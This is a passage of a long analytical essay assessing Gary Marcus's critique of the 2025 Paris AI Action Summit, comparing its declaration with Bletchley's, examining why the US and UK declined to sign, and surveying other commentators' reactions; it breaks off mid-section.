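# Gary Marcus's critique of the Paris AI Action Summit

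## What did the Paris summit change, and why did the US and the UK not sign?

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and that continued in Seoul in May 2024. The first two summits dealt mainly with the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Paris agenda was much wider, and safety was a small part of it. Some sixty countries and blocs signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

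That same month Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, published two short posts on his Substack newsletter, "Marcus on AI". He judged the summit a failure and attacked the US position there. Assessing that judgment requires knowing what the earlier summits had promised and what became of those promises in Paris. Some of this is easy to establish from official texts, but the evidence for other parts, especially the American motives, is weaker than the news coverage suggested.

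### What Bletchley and Seoul left behind

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union agreed a statement on the risks of advanced AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK Government in 2023, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Such harm could come from people misusing a model on purpose, or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system does something its makers did not want and they struggle to correct it. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

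The declaration was not binding. It also does not contain the phrase "existential risk", the usual term for the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Paris dropped language about catastrophic harm and control, though people later described it as the summit that dropped existential risk.

Bletchley had practical results too. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that on the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the French company Mistral and others, and backed a plan for governments and developers to work together on testing models. China was not part of that group. The summit also commissioned a scientific review of what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. The review, led by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, became the International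 AI Safety Report. Britain and the US set up the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

The Seoul summit was smaller, a "mini-summit" according to *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre. Ten countries and the EU pledged there to create their own safety institutes and link them in a network. AI companies, including two Chinese ones, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to identify and limit the risks of their models and to be open about how they did it. No regulator enforces these commitments. When an MP asked in June 2025 whether Google was complying, the British AI minister replied, in the words of *Google* (Clark, 2025), that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements".

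Governments also promised in Seoul to work out thresholds, meaning the levels of risk at which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France". The Paris summit was therefore expected to receive these proposals as well as a scientific report.

### From safety to action

France renamed the summit series when it became host. In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Laura Caroli interpreted "action" as adoption, since President Emmanuel Macron wanted to emphasize optimism and opportunity. He also wanted a larger summit than the British one, which was capped at 100 people from about 30 countries. The French brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which helped attract investors but, Caroli noted,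 made consensus much harder.

The summit attracted investors. Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI, which nearly all of the coverage described as private money for the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then announced 200 billion euros for Europe. According to Caroli, companies and investors had pledged 150 billion of that and the Commission was adding 50 billion; Torchio puts the public share at 58 billion. These are announcements of future spending, and adding them together would be unwise. The main public-interest project launched at the summit, a partnership called Current AI that supports open datasets and tools, started with 400 million dollars, according to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025). Macron's figure was nearly 300 times as large.

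Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* describes five streams in the official programme: AI in the public interest, jobs and working life, culture and innovation, trust, and the international governance of AI. Safety was part of the trust stream, which aimed to build trust in AI on the basis of "a scientific consensus on safety and security issues".

Shortly before the summit, Bengio and his colleagues published the full International AI Safety Report, which set out the state of the science and carried the names of more than a hundred experts. The organisers gave it a side event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the report was discussed in "a back room", and that participants hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around the city. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy,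 gave the same account of the back room in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Both writers were openly dismayed by the summit, but Caroli, who is more restrained, also reported that Bengio was everywhere at the side events and that safety was far from the main stage.

The safety commitments that companies made in Seoul also got little attention at the summit. Many of the signatories had written the safety frameworks they promised. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed new ones from Amazon, Microsoft and xAI (the last still a draft) and found them uneven but mostly serious attempts. According to Caroli, none of the firms presented its framework at the summit, and they used the stage to show products instead.

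### The two declarations compared

The summit's closing text, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", is non-binding, like its predecessor. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (Taipei Times, 2025) counted 799 words in it. Readers can compare the Bletchley text directly with the version published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, which includes the list of signatories.

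The Paris declaration does not cover catastrophic harm or loss of control, and it does not use the word "frontier". "Risk" or "risks" appears more than fifteen times in the Bletchley Declaration but only once in the Paris declaration, where the signatories commit to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning false or manipulated content.

The Paris statement also drops Bletchley's language on testing. The countries at Bletchley wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through safety tests and evaluations. They also set an agenda that included better evaluation methods and more expertise inside government. The closest the Paris text comes is the word "audit", in a long list of subjects that a new public-interest AI platform might support. It doesn't make anyone in particular responsible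 for testing. It also omits the thresholds promised in Seoul and, as the computer scientist Knott points out in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report.

Some safety language survived. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears twice, both times at the end of a string of adjectives that also includes "ethical". In a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and then "note" the voluntary commitments made there. In a diplomatic text, that is a weaker verb than the one they chose a paragraph earlier, where they "reaffirmed their commitment" to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

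The Paris summit changed the kind of follow-up that countries agreed on. The Bletchley countries had resolved to keep meeting at "future international AI Safety Summits" and set the next one for 2024. The Paris signatories instead looked forward to events that other bodies were already planning, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum on AI ethics.

The Paris declaration covers AI's energy use, market concentration and what automation may do to jobs, all of which the Bletchley declaration barely touched. The participants also agreed to set up observatories to study AI's effects on energy and work. People who suffer from these problems have no reason to think them less real than a runaway model. Paris did not abolish any rule, since Bletchley contained only encouragements and resolutions, but it did drop a shared warning. In 2023 the US, China and the EU had signed the statement that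 the most advanced AI could do catastrophic damage, and the Paris text fifteen months later had no such sentence.

### The leaked draft

None of this surprised people who had followed the preparations. The week before the summit, *Leaked*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, printed a full draft of the statement dated 30 January. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told the newsletter that the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". He thought that if the final version was similar, the new US administration would have no interest in signing it and Britain should seriously consider refusing too.

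Transformer later called the final text identical to the leak, and a line-by-line comparison shows almost no differences. The draft has "XX countries" where the final version has "over 100 countries", and one abbreviation is spelled out. The copy that went to EU member states on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has a different sentence on governance, though the change has no bearing on safety. It says the participants have "worked towards a mapping" of the field, where the leak and the final text have them taking note of discussions elsewhere. Somebody may have changed the line and changed it back, or the Council may have been using another version.

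According to the Council of the European Union's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025), all the member states' delegations had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Putting catastrophic risk back into the text in Paris would probably have meant reopening it with 27 governments.

### How many signed

Sources put the number of signatories between 57 and 61, and occasionally higher. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, including the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 entries. Most of the figures come from counting these entries in different ways. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* gives 57, which is the number of countries without the Vatican. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), reporting for the regulatory news service MLex, gave 58 countries and the two blocs. The BBC's *UK and US refuse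 to sign international AI declaration* gives the number as "60 countries", which is the total with the blocs included.

Caroli's count of 61 signatories does not match the list, and neither does the 64 in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Late signatures probably explain the differences. The Élysée Palace told reporters that more countries might join in the hours after the summit, according to a Guardian report carried in the Irish Examiner as *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

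Six of the 28 countries represented at Bletchley are missing from the Canadian list: the US, the UK, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several Bletchley countries besides the US and the UK "had refused to sign". The lists are consistent with that, although a country could also be missing because its ministry was slow to sign. China signed at both summits.

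### Why the UK stayed out

The British government gave its reasons on the day and hardly changed them afterwards. A spokesperson said that it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, and Keir Starmer's spokesperson said that they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". The government also pointed to other summit texts that it had signed, on sustainability and cybersecurity. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Clark (2025) added another, on AI and the workforce.

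These stated reasons fit the Paris text, which is vague on governance and has no passage on national security. The copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes a note, missing from the Canadian version, that limits the statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Britain started those summits, so it is unlikely to have objected to the exclusion of military AI. Its complaint was more likely about the dangers covered at Bletchley, such as AI making cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. British policy at the time supports this reading. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a report in The Times, noted that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, still intended to make safety testing mandatory, including for US companies. Within days of the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

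Still, many people did not believe it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". The Times wrote that Downing Street appeared to have sided with Washington. In the University of Oxford's comment, the philosopher John Tasioulas attributed the decision partly to strategic alignment with the US. The trade body UKAI suspected something similar, and its chief executive welcomed the chance to keep working closely with "our US partners".

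The UK government did little to clarify its objections. On the day itself, Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, told MLex that there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with", which is a different complaint from saying that the text left too much out. In late February the science minister, Vallance (2025), repeated the two official reasons in *Artificial Intelligence*. In April a Liberal Democrat peer, Baroness Kramer, asked him in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). When another peer raised the subject in July, a different minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the February answer almost word for word and identified no passage.

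Britain's stated reasons are coherent, but the evidence that they were the real ones is incomplete. A government that finds a harmless text too weak can sign it and say so, which is roughly what Britain did with the summit's other documents. A wish not to leave the US isolated would explain why Britain didn't do the same here, but no one has produced a document or named official to confirm that motive.

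### Why the US stayed out

Al Jazeera's *Paris AI summit* reported that the US gave no official explanation for not signing. The closest thing to one is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit against "excessive regulation". The only other evidence is reporting about American objections to the wording.

The better-supported part of that reporting concerns the wording of the title. Axios reported that US officials under President Biden had contributed to the draft, but its sources expected the Trump administration, three weeks into office when the summit opened, to refuse to sign. The Times reported that the Americans had pushed to remove the language about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and about "taking into account international frameworks". Caroli also heard that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies, diversity and the environment. These objections fit what the administration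 was saying about those subjects elsewhere, and they explain why the US did not sign, since all of that language stayed in.

The US also reportedly refused to accept any text that mentioned existential risk. If this is true, the Americans, and not only the French hosts, kept the subject out of the statement. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the first day of the summit that the US had insisted the statement not refer to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Torchio repeated the three objections as fact on 14 February, without attribution. Mowshowitz wrote that the American delegation had demanded silence on existential risk, and quoted a reaction from Ó hÉigeartaigh. All three accounts seem to repeat the same newspaper report, and none adds a named official or a document.

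The Times's own article on the refusals a day later at least loosely supports two of the three objections, since "sustainable" covers the environment and "international frameworks" covers the UN. The third, existential risk, is not among the American complaints it reports.

The draft contained no reference to existential or catastrophic risk on 30 January, ten days after Trump took office, and its wording barely changed afterwards. An American demand in February therefore cannot have removed one. The demand could have stopped somebody from adding a reference, or US officials could have made it in the administration's first days, but no source reports either. The French needed no persuading. Anne Bouverot, whom Macron had put in charge of the summit, had already dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The demand may well have been real, but the evidence for it is a single report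 in The Times, and French views are enough to explain the omission.

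## What did Marcus argue, and does the argument hold?

Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University. He wrote his doctorate on how children learn the English past tense differently from neural networks, the forerunners of today's chatbots. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he turned increasingly to politics, and in May 2023 he testified to the US Senate alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

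### What he wanted from governments before Paris

Marcus was calling for international governance of AI before the first summit. In April 2023, he and the researcher Anka Reuel published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in The Economist. They proposed a neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI that would involve governments, large technology companies, universities and civil society. The dangers they listed included cybercrime, election misinformation and new toxins, and they noted that some people also feared a long-term threat to humanity.

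Since 2017 he had also called for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member governments fund together. Marcus argued that some problems are too complex for one laboratory and not profitable enough for Google or Meta to pursue. At first he had medicine in mind. By 2023 he was applying the idea to safety, because nobody could guarantee that a language model's output would be accurate or that it would keep following its rules when users tried to get around them.

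Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Marcus complained that it seemed to be mostly about long-term risk, meaning future machines that escape human control. He thought this was a legitimate worry, but he also wanted governments to consider what criminals and terrorists could do with existing models. "We need to consider both current AI risk and AGI risk," he wrote. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas.

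After countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, Marcus announced in *My remarks on the just-signed Bletchley Declaration* that he had signed an open letter of protest, which more than 100 civil society groups backed. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), the letter's main complaint was that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most while a few corporations tried to shape the rules. The letter, as published by UNI Global Union, calls the summit a "closed-door event" too absorbed in "remote" existential risks, which is harsher than anything in Marcus's own post on the subject. Computer Weekly reported a response to the criticism about existential risks from Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, who said that people need not lose sleep over them now but that the consequences would be "incredibly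 serious" if they came about.

### The "train wreck" post

Marcus published *Paris AI Summit Train Wreck* while the delegates were still meeting and before the American and British refusals were final. He was open about his distance from the event ("I am not there"). Much of the post consists of other people's reactions, which he links with one-line comments. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, was "irate", and perhaps only Macron was grinning. As reporting, this adds little. Marcus's own contribution is a judgment on the leaked draft, and it takes him two sentences. Written out, with the two steps he left unsaid, the argument goes like this:

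1. The statement would accomplish little.
2. The people behind it could still say that they had addressed AI's risks.
3. (Unsaid) Such undeserved credit does harm, because it reduces the pressure to do something real.
4. (Unsaid) That harm is greater than whatever small good the statement does.
5. So governments should not sign it.

The first premise is mostly right about this text, but it doesn't hold for non-binding texts in general. The Bletchley Declaration was also non-binding, yet it led to a scientific report and the first safety institutes. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford also credits the earlier summits with the companies' safety frameworks, and he counted every top company investing billions in AI as covered by one. The earlier summits assigned specific tasks, such as writing a report or proposing thresholds. Paris did some of this for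 energy and employment. Nick Moës, director of the think tank The Future Society, told Transformer that the planned energy observatory was an "important step forward" and the public-interest AI platform "promising". He also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks, but the draft assigned no tasks for addressing them.

These projects did not depend on everyone signing, though. The draft described the platform as already launched by its founding members. A government could therefore refuse to sign without stopping the useful work, which helps Marcus's argument because refusing would do little harm.

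There is decent evidence for the second premise. Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the statement as "a global pledge to promote responsible AI development" in their Associated Press report, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*. When Britain declined to sign, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that the country was risking its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI, according to TweakTown's *Trump refuses to sign global AI declaration, calls for 'optimism over fear'*. So a text with almost nothing on safety earned its signatories a reputation for caring about safety, and the countries that stayed out lost some of theirs.

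The third premise is the weak one. Marcus gives no example of a government that did less because it had signed something, and the Paris summit is unlikely to provide one. The French organisers had little interest in catastrophic risk to begin with, and they are unlikely to have become more interested if their statement had collapsed.

Refusing to sign might still be worthwhile if it made room for a better text, but in Paris it didn't, at least in the short run. The text was all but settled before the summit opened, and no one had a stronger draft waiting. Marcus didn't promise that a better text would follow, and only wished everybody "better luck" next time. The remaining reason to refuse is to withhold credit, which works only if the government says what is missing. Otherwise, observers can't tell whether it found the text too weak or too strong. Wildeford was glad that the US and the UK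 had stayed out, and in the same passage he blamed the statement for having "fractured the international community".

Marcus's advice is therefore sound for a government that would sign something stronger and says so in public, but much less convincing as advice to everyone. He was also milder than some who agreed with him. Mowshowitz called the statement "actively worse than nothing", which is a bigger claim than saying it would accomplish little.

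Marcus ended by calling the event a "wasted opportunity", given "all the big names that were assembled". He didn't compare it with the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul, which he mentioned neither in this post nor in the next. Others did, including Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI. In Transformer's article on the leak, Miotti called the summit a "wasted opportunity" to build on the "historic progress" of Bletchley and Seoul. Marcus may have seen less to build on, given what he had said about Bletchley.

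In some ways the Paris summit was closer to what the 2023 open letter had asked for, with more participants and more attention to workers. But that may not have pleased Marcus. Transformer pointed out that even on present-day harms, the summit's statement only set up observatories, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary also found discussion of current harms "notably muted".

### Did companies capture the summit?

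Marcus introduced a social media post with the words "Regulatory capture seemed huge." Regulatory capture means that companies shape the public rules that are supposed to govern them. Marcus doesn't argue for the charge elsewhere in his text, so support for it has to come from evidence that others gathered, mostly about the French company Mistral.

Transformer reported that participants sat through endless promotion of Mistral and other French startups. It also pointed to a "revolving door", noting that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, is one of Mistral's founders. According to the PRAIRIE Institute, a French AI research centre, O was treasurer of Macron's 2017 presidential campaign and then an adviser to him. He was minister for digital affairs from 2019 to 2022 and joined Mistral in April 2023 as a co-founder, shareholder and public affairs adviser.

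The best evidence of influence concerns a different set of rules, the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against business lobbying in Brussels, argues that Mistral and the German firm Aleph Alpha got their governments to weaken the Act in late 2023. Mistral had 22 employees at the time, but it had a place at a dinner with Macron. The founder of Dust, another French startup at the Élysée, marvelled that he could say something one week and hear the state announce a policy based on it the next. The negotiators then dropped most of the duties the European Parliament had wanted for general-purpose models, and Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable". In *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, Bertuzzi (2024) adds that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft during the same period, so the lobbying may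 have served Microsoft's interests as well as Mistral's.

PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) reported that French senators alleged a conflict of interest in O's role. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and as a minister in 2022 he had said "we need more regulation". In May 2026 he told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that his positions had not changed at all, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He said he still wanted strict rules for risky uses, such as AI products for children, but opposed regulating a model because of the computing power used to train it. That idea, he said, entered the negotiations only after he had left office.

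This is fairly good evidence that Mistral influenced French policy on the AI Act, but it doesn't show that Mistral or anyone else captured the summit. According to the same hearing record, O's advisory role ended in February 2024, a year before Paris, and none of these sources describes a company asking for a change to the declaration. The declaration did suit Mistral, which had promised a safety framework in Seoul and, as Wildeford noted, hadn't produced one. But a president who wants investment and a national champion has his own reasons to turn a summit into a trade fair. Capture plausibly describes the climate in which French officials worked, but Marcus stated it with more confidence than the evidence allows.

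### "Taming Silicon Valley" and Vance's speech

Marcus published the second post, *Everything I warned about in Taming Silicon Valley is rapidly becoming our reality*, on 11 February, hours after JD Vance spoke in Paris. In it he summarises the thesis of *Taming Silicon Valley*, his book from the previous September. He argues that a few technology magnates are gaining too much power and overselling language models, and that governments believe them and follow their lead. This leaves the public with "little or no regulation" of serious risks, including cybercrime, misinformation, bias and military reliance on inadequate systems. As a last resort, he says, citizens can protest or boycott generative AI.

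Marcus explained the economics behind this more clearly in an interview when the book came out, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024). He compared AI companies to factories that dump chemicals in the river and leave society to clean up. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost of a product that falls on people other than its maker and buyer. His examples included teenage girls harassed with fake nude images and voters fed misinformation. He had about eleven policy proposals, including transparency about training data, tests before wide release, and tax incentives for socially useful AI. The most important was a permanent federal agency for AI, comparable to the one that approves medicines.

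Vance's speech was almost the reverse of this programme. According to Roll Call's full transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four main points. He said first that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that the US wanted to be other countries' partner of choice. Second, he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Third, he said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship. Fourth, he said the administration would favour workers, and that he expected AI to make them more productive and never replace them.

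Vance aimed much of the rest of his speech at Europe. He complained about the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and said that its data protection law, the GDPR, imposed heavy compliance costs on small firms. He warned governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and near the end he said his approach did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

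Marcus called the phrase "excessive regulation" sophistry. Excessive regulation is bad by definition, so a warning against it proves nothing until someone shows that the existing rules are excessive. Marcus argued that Vance had no evidence of this for the US, which "arguably" had almost no AI regulation. This criticism is fair for the US, since Vance named no American rule that was holding AI back. His two European examples are laws about platforms and personal data.

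Marcus went further and said Vance had implied that any regulation of AI would be excessive. The speech doesn't quite support that, because Vance asked for international rules that foster the technology instead of strangling it. In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, thought Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks. He even found Vance's line about safety concerns stronger in some respects than anything in the leaked summit statement. Still, this is a generous reading of one sentence, and Vance mentioned no AI safety rule that he would support.

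Adam Thierer, defending the speech in the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, makes some of the argument that Vance left out. He cites Europe as evidence, arguing that layers of precautionary rules discouraged innovation and investment there and that the continent now produces few leading technology companies. If America copied Europe, he argues, autocracies such as China would fill the gap, and free speech and privacy would suffer along with growth. He also thought the earlier summits were gloomy events where "anti-innovation interest groups" tried to slow AI down.

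This is a better answer to Marcus than anything in the speech, because a country with few rules can still have reason to fear ending up with many. But the evidence is thin. Europe's weakness in technology has other possible causes, and Cédric O, who complains about compliance costs himself, told the French inquiry that the first problem was money. When the inquiry's rapporteur asked him for macroeconomic studies of the GDPR's effect on companies, he had none, and she said nobody else had been able to supply one. Thierer also doesn't address Marcus's main question, which is who pays when a product harms people who never bought it.

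### Who wants the rules?

Vance also worried about capture, but while Marcus feared that companies would talk governments out of regulating, Vance feared they would talk governments into rules that would shut out smaller rivals. He said the people calling for the toughest regulation are often those who already lead the market, and that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford comment, read this as essentially an argument about competition.

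Both things can happen, but Vance's version is awkward for Marcus, because he and Altman both recommended licensing and safety reviews before release in the Senate in 2023. Anyone who wants a licensing agency needs to address the fact that a large company can afford such a process much more easily than a startup can.

By February 2025, though, the big companies mostly opposed regulation. Wildeford wrote that they were lobbying hard against it, and Adamson and Madhani reported that Altman, in Paris, dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe. Brundage shared the worry about industry capture, but observed that company leaders kept warning about catastrophe even though they had little to gain from it under this administration. He also observed that the International AI Safety Report seemed well protected from industry influence. Vance's question is sensible to ask about any particular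 rule, but it doesn't explain why people worry about AI safety.

Marcus predicted from the speech that the administration would "do everything in its power to protect businesses, and nothing to protect individuals". A single consumer protection law would refute that prediction if it were taken literally, but his underlying argument is more careful. Markets do not correct externalities by themselves, so if AI has large ones and the government doesn't step in, citizens bear the harm. This argument doesn't depend on Marcus's low opinion of the technology, since a more capable model is also more useful to a fraudster. But federal regulation is not the only remedy, because victims can sue and states can legislate. Marcus knew this, and in the interview with Hendrix he pointed to gaps in existing law. For instance, defamation usually depends on intent, which a chatbot doesn't have.

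Marcus agreed with Vance on one subject, the danger of authoritarian governments using AI. He then asked where it would lead if the US let "a private, AI-focused citizen" into Treasury records, evidently meaning Elon Musk.

### The same refusal for opposite reasons

On the first day of the summit, Marcus wanted governments not to sign the statement, and on the second he attacked the US for its reasons for not signing. He objected that the statement demanded too little of governments. The US, he wrote, had "apparently" told the organisers that it would sign nothing that mentioned AI's environmental harms or existential risks. That report has little support, as Marcus partly concedes by writing "apparently", but if it is true, his two positions are consistent because the US refused for a different reason from his.

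If the French had added a firm passage on catastrophic risk, with testing duties and a deadline, Marcus's objection would have weakened and the reported American objection would have strengthened. Cutting every reference to inclusion, sustainability and international frameworks might have persuaded the US to sign, but would have given Marcus no more reason to approve.

The British government's stated reasons were much closer to his. Downing Street also complained that the text did too little, in its case on governance and national security. The match is only partial, and Marcus doesn't discuss the British position in either post. A stronger passage on national security might have satisfied the British government while still leaving out misinformation, bias and the question of who pays for them.

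## How did other observers judge the summit?

Marcus judged the summit from a distance and in a few lines. Many others wrote about it that month, including several who had been in Paris, and most gave fuller reasons. They largely agreed that governments had dropped the subject of extreme risks. Whether they minded depended mostly on how seriously they already took those risks. Far fewer said whether governments should have signed the declaration, and some who agreed on what it lacked disagreed about signing.

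### Alarm at the neglect of catastrophic risk

Tegmark complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process that began at Bletchley. MacCarthy's reply, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), uses the same image in its title but celebrates the event. In Parmy Olson's column, Tegmark called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". According to Caroli, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

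Shakeel Hashim, who covered the summit for Transformer, wrote that Paris was supposed to build on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul and instead "ignored them entirely". That is slightly too strong, since the declaration did at least note the companies' commitments.

Hashim blamed countries for protecting their own narrow interests, and he thought only real international agreements could overcome this. His explanation is plausible, but it makes such agreements look harder to reach. If national interests could split the participants over a short, non-binding text, a binding agreement between the US and China was a long way off.

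Mowshowitz thought the summit was worse than a missed opportunity because governments had used it to coordinate against safety. He saw the EU's withdrawal of a planned AI liability law as part of the same shift. He wrote that Britain was right to refuse the declaration and had given the right reason, but he thought the Americans were wrong to refuse it over its language on diversity. In his anger, he also wrote that the declaration didn't even mention previous commitments, though it did mention them briefly.

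Mowshowitz expected only the companies' safety frameworks to survive from the summits. He would trust such voluntary promises if there were few companies, they cooperated, outsiders could see what they were doing, and governments would step in if things went wrong. He thought only the first of these conditions roughly held.

Bengio was more polite, acknowledging important discussions, notably on health and the environment. But according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), he also wrote on X that science showed major risks arriving soon enough that leaders should take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the opportunity to do so.

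"Missed opportunity" was also the verdict of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Anthropic's statement doesn't discuss the declaration. It lists three subjects for the next summit:

- keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, partly by governing the supply of chips
- the security risks of AI, from help with weapons to systems that act on their own in dangerous ways
- the disruption of labour markets

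An American company with Chinese competitors has an obvious interest in the first. But Amodei asked for more on the second than Seoul had delivered. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous abilities, including through outside evaluators. He was blunter on the Hard Fork podcast. In a passage that Reece (2025) posted, he said that people would look back in 2026 and 2027, and that some of those at the conference were "going to look like fools".

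Much of this urgency came from forecasts. Amodei expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. His company sells AI, so it has reasons to make such predictions. The advocacy group Encode supported its case for rapid progress with a source that had less commercial interest, Bengio's report, which notes several times that important advances occurred between its writing in December 2024 and its publication in January 2025.

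### Disappointment over industry, workers and energy

Other critics hardly mentioned catastrophe. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, attended as delegates. The summit was meant to counter the hype about AI and offer a public-interest alternative, but Kak and Myers West feared that the idea of a global AI race was about to overshadow that alternative. They argued that governments that believe they are in a race court the few firms that control the infrastructure and settle the terms in private, and that the race distracts everyone from asking what the technology is for. They supported the French plan for an open, public-interest AI ecosystem, but expected it to fail unless governments also confronted the power of those firms.

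Kak and Myers West gave no examples of such private conversations, but OpenAI executives gave something close to one. They told Axios that in private meetings government leaders were more interested in getting huge data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety. That story suited OpenAI, but it fits what Kak and Myers West described.

They objected that official plans offered employees retraining rather than a decisive say in how, or whether, employers use AI. Christy Hoffman, the head of UNI Global Union, warned at the summit that AI would probably displace many millions of people within five years.

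A commentary from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about industry. It described the summit as very critical of AI monopolies and as giving the technology giants little reason to be pleased. The declaration offers some support for this in brief phrases on market concentration, consumers and intellectual property, but it has no measures to back them up.

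AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated systems, was more positive. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp wrote that the sustainability of AI had finally reached international politics and was "there to stay". They also welcomed Current AI, a new public-interest partnership. They disliked the assumption, common to many of the other announcements, that the world needed bigger models, more infrastructure and lighter rules, and that nuclear power would resolve the environmental objections. France's new Coalition for Sustainable AI had no enforceable obligations. AlgorithmWatch declined to take part in what it called window-dressing and joined a separate coalition of more than 100 civil society groups.

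Wildeford thought the concern about energy was out of proportion, because a ChatGPT query uses about as much energy as two minutes of YouTube video. That is a fair point about one person's use, but it doesn't answer the organisers' worry about total use. They cited a forecast that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023.

The Ada Lovelace Institute made both kinds of criticism. According to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025), it said that the agenda lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits and that a few large companies could charge "extortionate" rent for access to AI.

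### The case for changing the subject

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agreed with Tegmark about what had happened but was delighted by it. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MacCarthy writes that politicians were embarrassed to endorse science fiction but afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted the term "AI safety", which was loose enough to cover ordinary dangers while keeping the "doomers" quiet.

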